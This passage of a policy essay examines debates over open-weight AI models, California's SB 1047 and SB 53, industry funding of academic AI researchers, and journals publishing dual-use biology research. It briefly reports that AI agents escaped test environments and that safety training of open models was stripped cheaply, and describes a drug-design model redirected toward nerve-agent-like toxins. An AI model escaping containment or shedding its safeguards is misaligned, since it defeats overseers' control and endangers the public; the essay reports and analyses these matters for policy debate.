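The history is also more complicated than LeCun suggests. In 2017 the historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the supposed Ottoman ban on printing and found little good evidence that the sultans ever issued one, although Muslims did not print books in Arabic script in Istanbul until the 1720s. European states did restrict printing, by licensing printers and censoring books. LeCun is right that most people now regret the censorship, but few regret that these states also held printers responsible for libel.

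The comparison has a more basic weakness, because a book on explosives leaves its reader to do the work, while an AI agent can do some of it. LeCun answers that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, which would make them quite like a library. But in the UN speech he made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks they can invent things. Breaking into computers is largely coding, so by his own account the models are more than a library in one of the fields where people most fear misuse.

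### What open weights leave out

LeCun argues for open science, but Meta mostly released model weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that such releases come without the full training code or datasets. Other researchers can test the models thoroughly, but they can't repeat the training or find out where a flaw came from.

The missing recipe for an AI model includes the training text, how the developer filtered it, and the failed experiments. Without the text, scientists can't easily rule out the benchmark contamination at issue in the xAI case. If the model favours one political party, they can measure the bias but can only guess whether it came from the data or from later adjustments.

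Meta disclosed less about its training data as it released its model weights more freely. Its paper on the first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training text and their proportions. One source was a collection of pirated books, and authors cited that disclosure when they sued the company. The Llama 2 paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore find it safer to release a model than to disclose how the model was made.

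The dispute over the word "open" is about these omissions. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the code and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama did not qualify. Its licence also required very large companies to ask Meta's permission, and Meta later withheld some versions from users based in the European Union. Meta answered that no single definition fits AI. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has shown that full openness is possible by releasing its OLMo models with the data, the code and versions saved during training.

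LeCun seems aware of the difference. At the UN he began to say "open-source AI platforms", then corrected himself to "open AI platforms, I should say". His standard for research is that other scientists must be able to verify a result themselves, and open weights meet it only in part. They let outsiders study the model, which is valuable for safety, but not check the research that produced it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

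The video that provoked LeCun in November 2026 showed Amodei testifying to a Senate committee on 25 July 2023. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. Amodei said that once the company releases the weights, the model is "entirely out of your hands". The signatories of the industry letter accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

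One of LeCun's replies is that developers can adjust a language model not to give dangerous answers. He said so in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Such adjustments work better for closed models than for open ones, because anyone who has the weights can reverse them. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars, and the model kept its general abilities.

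LeCun's main reply is that the dangers are greatly overstated. He also told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, which he blamed on badly designed environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). That may be a fair criticism of the laboratories, but it doesn't help much with open weights, because whoever downloads a model decides whether to contain it.

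The history of GPT-2 partly supports LeCun. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice-president for research, withheld the full version of this language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Later that year Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of its texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size 6.72, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was exaggerated, but withholding the model delayed science by only nine months, whereas releasing a dangerous model could not have been undone. A false alarm about a weak text generator is also little evidence about models that can write software.

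Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues offered a more careful defence of open models in 2024. They proposed counting only the marginal risk, which is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. Much of the alarm about open models at the time had not met this test. Marginal risk can change as models improve, and it differs between fields. Defenders can often repair software within days of learning about a flaw. In a post for Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei argued that biology is different, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence against it would take years. If that is right, the claim that openness helps defenders is much stronger for computer security than for pandemics.

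LeCun and Amodei are closer in principle than their insults suggest. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun accepts that a laboratory could raise its threshold for publishing for safety reasons, though he warns that secrecy would slow the laboratory down. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic has ever asked for a ban. They disagree about whether any model is yet dangerous enough to withhold, which is a factual question that an appeal to scientific freedom can't settle.

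Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Comparing this to a ban on printing is a stretch, but LeCun has reason to be wary of how such tests would work. If two companies build equally capable models, one closed and one open, and the regulator lets each count its safeguards, the closed company can point to its monitoring and its power to exclude users. The open one can't promise either. The same rule would then allow the closed model's release and block the open one's. This may be justified if the open model is more dangerous, but legislators should say explicitly that they are making that choice.

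### Does Meta's interest discredit the argument?

In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's motives. He explained that Apple's control over the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If many developers used Llama, their improvements would also benefit Meta. Because Meta earned its money from advertising, it lost far less by giving a model away than a company that sold access to one would have. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

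A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). By then the company was offering some researchers pay packages of 100 million dollars or more, so it also had more to protect. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama.

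In July Zuckerberg declared that he wanted to put technology into more people's hands, and Meta then partly reversed itself. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify it for almost any purpose. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the old Llama licences. On 15 October Meta announced the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The weights fill 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so running the model takes expensive equipment, though far less than training it would.

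Muse Spark Open comes with licence conditions, and Meta says it is less capable than Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta had introduced Muse Wonder three days earlier without releasing its weights. Releasing only the second-best model can be sensible for safety, because the company can watch for misuse of the stronger model while it still controls the weights. But a company that wanted the goodwill of openness without helping its competitors would do the same, so the pattern of releases fits both explanations.

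None of this makes the argument for openness wrong. Outsiders caught the misleading Llama 4 score because Meta had published the weights, and would have caught it whatever Meta's motives were. People can judge an argument that lays out its evidence without trusting whoever makes it. A company's interests matter when the public has to take its word, such as when it says that its unreleased model is harmless or too dangerous to share. They also affect how long a commitment is likely to last. Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons applied while Meta was not selling its models, so people who relied on Llama had no grounds to expect the policy to survive a change in Meta's business.

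The same caution applies to LeCun's opponents. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign the industry letter, and that it depends on selling access to closed models. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling such access, but they signed. LeCun has an interest as well, since AMI Labs is betting that language models are a dead end, and investors will find that easier to believe if they think the rival technology is overrated. But he has defended openness under two employers and pressed Meta's leaders to support it when they were reluctant. That is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

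## Professors and companies against California's SB 1047

In September 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He signed as a professor at New York University and left out his job at Meta. This matters because readers tend to take a professor's objection as a judgement about science and a company's as lobbying. Professors and companies used many of the same arguments against the bill, while other professors and many company employees supported it.

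### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August after several rounds of amendments. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only be adjusted for inflation. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's targets as models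 so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. It had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that endangered the public. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It had to record these tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

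The bill's definition of critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

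The bill required developers to take reasonable care, a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases. The attorney general could sue a developer that violated the bill. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the bill's threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports that an earlier version allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and that legislators removed this provision at Anthropic's request. The final text did limit the large penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but it listed injunctions among the remedies without that condition.

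The bill could also have benefited universities. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium would have planned it by January 2026, but only if the legislature budgeted money for it. In a letter included in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition of opponents complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute to a "mere feasibility study". They were right, since the final text required a plan and a cost estimate but did not commit the state to buying any computers.

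### The objections of professors, companies and investors

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the best-known attack on the bill from a university. She led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of modern computer vision, and co-directed Stanford HAI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published on 6 August, Li (2024) predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. Universities can't afford to train large models, so their students study open models, whose weights companies have released. Li thought companies would release fewer of them if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off.

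Academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a joint statement against the bill. The state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes parts of the statement (CalChamber, 2024). Like Li, the signatories expected fewer open releases. They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting", meaning that nobody had a sound method for predicting what a model might do. Researchers at Caltech made the related point that it was virtually impossible to guarantee that a model would never cause catastrophic harm. Brookings replies that the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and expressly stated that this did not mean certainty.

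Meta raised the measurement problem even earlier, in a June letter to Wiener quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Rob Sherman of Meta wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing described in the bill. He also thought the bill's demands on open-source developers were unrealistic. According to The Markup (2024), Google and the start-up investor Y Combinator also wrote to legislators. Google argued that some of the requirements were technically infeasible.

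In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) objected on different grounds. It supported the aim of safe development but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers might leave California, but it did not argue that the bill would violate freedom of research. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

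The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) came closest to claiming a freedom of research for companies. In a letter to Wiener, it attributed American success to a tradition in which businesses are free to "research, develop, innovate, and publish" before they offer a product to the public. But the firm described this as sound policy and did not claim it as a right. Its constitutional objections were that the bill burdened trade between states, reached beyond California's borders and was too vague. The tradition also has exceptions, since a company that works with dangerous pathogens has to follow safety rules long before it has a product to sell.

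Professors and companies agreed about open release, liability for misuse and the weakness of safety tests. They sometimes opposed the bill together, for example through the AI Alliance, whose founding members include Meta, IBM and Berkeley. Other opponents had a stake in open models but sold little that the bill would cover. Mozilla (2024) wrote jointly with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to ask for changes that would protect open-source developers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that small companies have advanced models only because bigger ones share them.

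The professors added arguments about students and the shortage of computers at universities, which companies had no reason to dwell on. The professors said less than the companies about interstate commerce, trade secrets and the advantages of federal law. If Li's argument about access had been correct, it would have been a good reason to change the bill even if every company that repeated it did so out of self-interest.

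### Academics and company staff who supported the bill

The day after Li's article appeared, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They pointed out that the bill would not require developers to get a licence or an agency's permission before training a model. TIME reports that they feared severe risks from the next generation of models and thought the state regulated hairdressers more closely than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

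Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who often criticises the AI industry, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her article failed to tell readers how few models the bill covered. He also wrote that the bill demanded only reasonable safeguards, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who had recently spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, also supported the bill. He thought it would help most if the dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond step by step, and *In Support of SB 1047* did not claim that it would stop a sudden disaster.

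Company employees also disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in September. One signatory was Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team before leaving for Anthropic. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm.

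That is useful evidence against Meta's claim that such testing had no basis, because some of the signatories did this work, but it doesn't prove that the tests were good. A laboratory can find out whether a model gives correct instructions for a dangerous experiment without knowing whether a novice could follow them. But the bill let developers write their own protocols rather than requiring a particular benchmark, and a judge would have compared these protocols with what other leading developers did. The professors' complaint about unscientific forecasts was therefore a good reason to keep the standard flexible, though flexibility also made the law less predictable, as Andreessen Horowitz complained.

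The staff statement also has some weight because employees with equity were arguing against their own financial interest. That was not necessarily true of those who had moved to a competitor or a safety organisation.

Supporters and opponents of the bill worked in the same departments. At Berkeley, Russell supported it, while several of his colleagues asked Newsom to veto it. In his defence of academic freedom, Robert Post argued that courts and legislatures defer to a profession partly because its members can tell good work from bad. AI researchers had no shared judgement about SB 1047 for lawmakers to defer to, so neither side could claim to speak for the field in a dispute with the state.

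### The effect on university research

Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. A Berkeley group that downloaded a covered model and spent $50,000 adapting it to read medical scans would have had no duties as a developer, because the final text reserved that term for whoever did the original training or spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A university's own computers would also have fallen outside the rules for computing clusters, which applied only to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that speed would have taken tens of thousands of the best AI chips of the time.

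Opponents often said otherwise. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the July draft would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. After the August amendments, a business coalition still listed academics who apply models among the people affected, in a paper published by the trade association CCIA (2024). According to Brookings, this may have been the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill.

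Li's worry about the future was more reasonable. If governments gave universities enough money to train models of this size, the bill might cover them. Even then, a public university could have argued that the bill did not apply to it, because the definition of a "person" listed individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A private university such as Stanford could not have argued this. But a model that helped people build weapons would be as dangerous at Stanford as at Google. Universities already follow safety rules for other hazardous research, and a project with 100 million dollars for computing could probably pay for an audit.

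Li's objection to the kill switch was stronger than her critics acknowledged. In June, legislators had limited the shutdown requirement for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled, but they did not apply this limit to the words "a covered model". Andreessen Horowitz took this to mean that developers would need a kill switch even for models they had released. Marcus read the bill as not requiring this. Brookings calls the text ambiguous and notes that the final amendments fixed the problem by limiting the requirement to models the developer controlled. A company could then release a model's weights without having to be able to shut down every copy. The legislature had in effect accepted Li's objection, but opponents kept predicting the end of open-source AI.

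The most serious remaining objection was that companies would stop releasing their best models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics expected greater liability to discourage companies such as Meta from releasing them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open-source work. Yet a careful lawyer at Meta might well have advised against a release. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and the bill required developers to consider such modifications. If the unprotected model could help someone attack a power grid, Meta would have found it hard to defend the release as reasonable care.

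In the short run this would have changed little for universities. Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, less than half the threshold. Later models might have crossed it, and professors would then have lost the chance to study the internals of some of them, which would have hurt research, particularly on safety. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, made this point when he signed the veto letter.

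But professors can lose a research tool without losing academic freedom. The bill did not tell them what to study, and it left them free to publish papers about covered models. Their access depended on Meta's willingness to release its models, and Meta later withheld the weights of Muse Spark although no safety law required it to. Professors who want dependable access have a stronger case for public computing resources, or for a legal right to examine company models, than for leaving companies unregulated.

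The bill might also have helped outside researchers, who could have learned from its redacted protocols and audit reports how companies tested their models. That would have improved openness to checking by others, one of the four conditions of academic freedom. The improvement would have been limited, because developers could keep the detailed test records private and might have redacted the most interesting parts of what they published. William Wang, a professor at Santa Barbara, feared that SB 1047 would divert money from teaching and research at the University of California. He did not say how, and nothing in the final text takes money from a campus.

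### Financial ties on both sides

Li had founded a company, World Labs, that builds models of three-dimensional space. Fortune (2024) reports that the company had raised 230 million dollars by the time of the veto. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main investors. Fortune's author note for her August article did not mention World Labs, although the press had reported on the company in July. Li also wrote that the bill would hurt "little tech", a phrase Andreessen Horowitz had used in the title of a political manifesto a month before. The phrase was already in circulation by then, so her use of it is poor evidence that anybody coordinated the article.

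The *Open Letter* seeking a veto raised a similar problem. It lists 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. The first three are Ion Stoica, Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all with their Berkeley titles. Stoica and Zaharia also co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company that had released an open model, DBRX, that March and counted Andreessen Horowitz among its early investors. Most of the other signatories identified themselves as founders, investors or company staff. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which also opposed the bill, showed such ties more clearly than the letter did, listing LeCun's posts at NYU and Meta side by side.

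The bill's supporters also had ties to AI companies and funders. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. According to Fortune (2024), he advised xAI, and the centre received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from an audit requirement. He gave up his equity after critics pointed this out. Open Philanthropy had given about 5.6 million dollars to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016. The grant-maker's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another donor to groups that supported the bill. Hinton had worked for Google for ten years.

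Readers needed to know about both professors' shares in start-ups and their grants from foundations. A grant doesn't make a professor rich as shares can, but a research centre that depends on a donor worried about catastrophe would risk its income if its director decided the worry was exaggerated.

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with two seats for academics who were experts in AI. It would, sensibly, have barred every member from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Some of the professors best qualified for those seats would have had to sell their shares or stay off the board.

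### What studies of industry funding can show

Such ties are common in AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas searched the public CVs of 135 AI researchers on the computer science faculties of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. According to WIRED's 2020 account, they could determine how 83 were funded. Of these, 48 (58 percent) had received grants, fellowships or other funding from one of 14 technology companies. When the Abdallas included past jobs and internships, 32 of 33 researchers who worked on the ethics of AI had some financial tie.

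The share of researchers with company money could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the 52 with missing CVs had it, to 74 percent, if all of them did. The sample also covers only four famous departments, which probably get more company money than others. Even at 36 percent, a legislature seeking expert advice will often hear from people with ties to industry.

In a 2023 paper in Science, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's influence on AI research as a whole. They found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies, alone or with universities, also held 62 percent of the top results on standard benchmarks in areas such as image recognition and translation before 2017, and 91 percent from 2020. These figures show that academics increasingly need companies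 as partners, but they don't measure how the partnership affects anyone's opinions.

In a 2021 study, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers' careers through the affiliations listed in their publications. They found a growing net flow from universities to companies. Deep learning researchers and more highly cited researchers were more likely to move. People who went to industry therefore differed from their colleagues before a company paid them, and any later comparison of the two groups has to account for that.

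*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compares the topics studied by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those studied by six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, the researchers selected 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems after release, such as bias. The researchers also found large gaps in work on misinformation, medical and financial uses, and persuasive or addictive design.

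Li complained that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes, the kind of problem that Strauss and colleagues found companies neglecting. The bill concentrated on testing before release, which companies preferred to study. Li's article therefore doesn't simply repeat industry's research priorities. But Strauss and colleagues compared employers, so their comparison doesn't establish whether professors with company grants choose different topics from professors without them.

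Max Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) examined the funding recorded for about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020. That is far below the Abdallas' 58 percent, largely because a grant to a professor may not appear on every paper the professor writes, and acknowledgements don't list consulting fees or company shares. Conference papers alone would therefore give a legislator a poor idea of how many experts have industry ties.

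Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly for research on social media. They compared the declarations in studies from leading journals with public records of earlier funding, joint papers and employment. About half of the studies had disclosable ties to the industry, and most of those ties were undeclared. The studies with ties also focused less on the effects of platform design. These findings may not apply to AI research, although several of the same companies fund both fields, and a joint paper from years earlier is weak evidence of bias.

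None of this shows that anyone bought a professor's opinion of SB 1047. If 58 percent of AI professors had company funding and it had no effect on their politics, about 58 percent of the professors who opposed the bill would have such funding, as would about 58 percent of those who supported it. A reporter who searched only the opponents' CVs would find plenty of ties and might wrongly conclude that the money explained the opposition. A fair test would compare the opponents with supporters and with the many professors who signed nothing. No published study appears to have done this for SB 1047.

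Even a clear difference between the groups would have several possible explanations. Companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them. Professors who like building products may be more likely both to start companies and to distrust regulators. Those who have worked in industry may also know better how much an audit costs. Li's concern about access was probably sincere, whatever effect World Labs had on her view of the bill. She and her colleagues at Stanford had been asking the federal government for public computing resources for academics since 2020, years before the company existed.

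Tobacco research has produced stronger evidence than the AI studies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. The study couldn't show whether money had changed anyone's mind, but it compared conclusions on a single question, which none of the AI studies has done.

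An expert's ties to a company give legislators a reason to check the expert's argument, and anyone could check the main arguments about SB 1047 against the bill's text. The text supported Li's point about the kill switch until legislators amended it, but it did not support the claim that the bill would regulate ordinary academics. An expert's interests matter more when legislators have to rely on the expert's judgement, for example about how many companies would stop releasing models.

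### The veto, the expert report and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in part in a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He said that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might make the public feel safer than it was. His objection was to the bill's design and did not depend on any claim about scientific freedom.

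He also asked Li, a leading opponent of the bill, to help lead a group of experts who would advise on new rules. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley and a former head of research laboratories at Microsoft. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025 after a public draft in March, was more demanding of industry than Li's appointment might have suggested.

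Li, Cuéllar and Chayes recommended that developers disclose more about their training data, security and safety tests. They also wanted independent evaluation and a system for reporting incidents like the one in aviation. They drew on the history of tobacco companies, which had known about dangers and kept the evidence from the public. They wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to biological and other weapons risks had grown even since their draft. A recommendation especially relevant to universities was to give researchers who test a company's model in good faith a "safe harbor", legal protection like that available to people who look for security flaws. They neither endorsed nor opposed any particular bill.

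Senator Scott Wiener used the report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office described it as putting the group's recommendations into law. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but dropped the one for training cost. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers that also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

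Developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. An earlier analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also described this 24-hour rule. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation from a large developer.

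SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that opponents had attacked most. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or an annual audit, or prohibit companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can therefore publish open weights as long as it describes its precautions honestly. This removes most of the professors' objection about access, but leaves the state to rely on public pressure if a company discloses a serious danger and releases the model anyway.

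Li's worry about universities that might one day train frontier models is still partly unanswered. Stanford's annual revenue is far above 500 million dollars, so the revenue test would not exempt it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, that explicitly exempted accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. CalCompute returned in SB 53, again as a plan that depends on money from a later budget.

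SB 53 gives outside scientists more information than they had before, including claims about testing that they can compare across companies. But the legislature left out the safe harbor that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes recommended. A professor who doubts a company's published results still needs access to the model to check them, and the company can refuse.

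## Company research on dangerous biology in academic journals

Although a company can refuse to let a professor test its model, a journal can refuse to publish the company's paper until other scientists can check it. Editors find this power hardest to use when the details a company withholds might help someone make a weapon. Scientists call such research dual-use because the same result could be used in medicine or in an attack. Company scientists published three papers with possible misuses in leading journals, in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and left something out of each. They wanted the recognition that academic science gives to published work, and were not claiming freedom from a government. The scientists who protested against one of the papers were claiming a right to check it.

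### A drug company's toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse this technology. The company's scientists had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins, but by their own account they had never considered such misuse. For the talk, they had their drug-design model search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

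Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, with two outside co-authors, described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They reported its purpose, its running time, the number of molecules and a chart of predicted toxicity. They withheld details of the method from readers but showed them to the journal's reviewers. According to the review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, they meant the paper as a warning, not a recipe. They showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but nobody made or tested any of the new molecules to confirm their predicted toxicity.

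In a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that before submitting the paper, the authors cut it themselves and got Spiez's approval. The editor and reviewers then cut more, and Ekins says they "censored" it. Here academic reviewers did the cutting, whereas at Google managers had softened their own scientists' papers. Ekins was still asking afterwards whether the paper should have been published at all.

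Secrecy may also have suited the company, since its model was a commercial product. But the company let the reviewers see the method, so some outsiders could judge whether the claim was sound. Other readers have to trust the reviewers. That was a small loss for a paper whose message was that drug designers should think about misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call", and a company could act on it without repeating the experiment. The loss would be greater if a government used the figure of 40,000 to measure the danger, because readers can't tell how many of the molecules are realistic.

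### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses it to design medicines. When Nature published the paper on 8 May 2024, the companies released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could run up to ten predictions a day on a website, but only for non-commercial work and with restrictions on which molecules they could enter. The paper included pseudocode, a readable outline of the program that computers can't run.

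Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to Nature, objected that the pseudocode and website provided with the paper were not enough to test its claims. One of the ten authors, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Outsiders couldn't enter new drug-like molecules on the website, although predictions about such molecules were central to the paper. Testing 1,000 permitted molecules would have taken one user a hundred days, and turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this much disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website". By 28 May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to Undark.

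Nature and DeepMind gave different reasons for the lack of open code in the AlphaFold 3 paper. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that Nature considers many factors, including biosecurity, when it accepts a paper without open code, and works with researchers on alternatives such as pseudocode. Her statement, in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), described general policy and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. DeepMind had said that offering access through a website was the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests, according to a Nature news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

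*The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* reports that Nature also defended its decision by saying that AlphaFold 3 was privately funded and that its website was open to the public. Private funding entitled DeepMind to keep its code, but it doesn't justify a journal waiving its own rules. The funding was also not wholly private, because AlphaFold 3 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists built over decades, mostly with public money. Replacing the collection would cost about 20 billion dollars.

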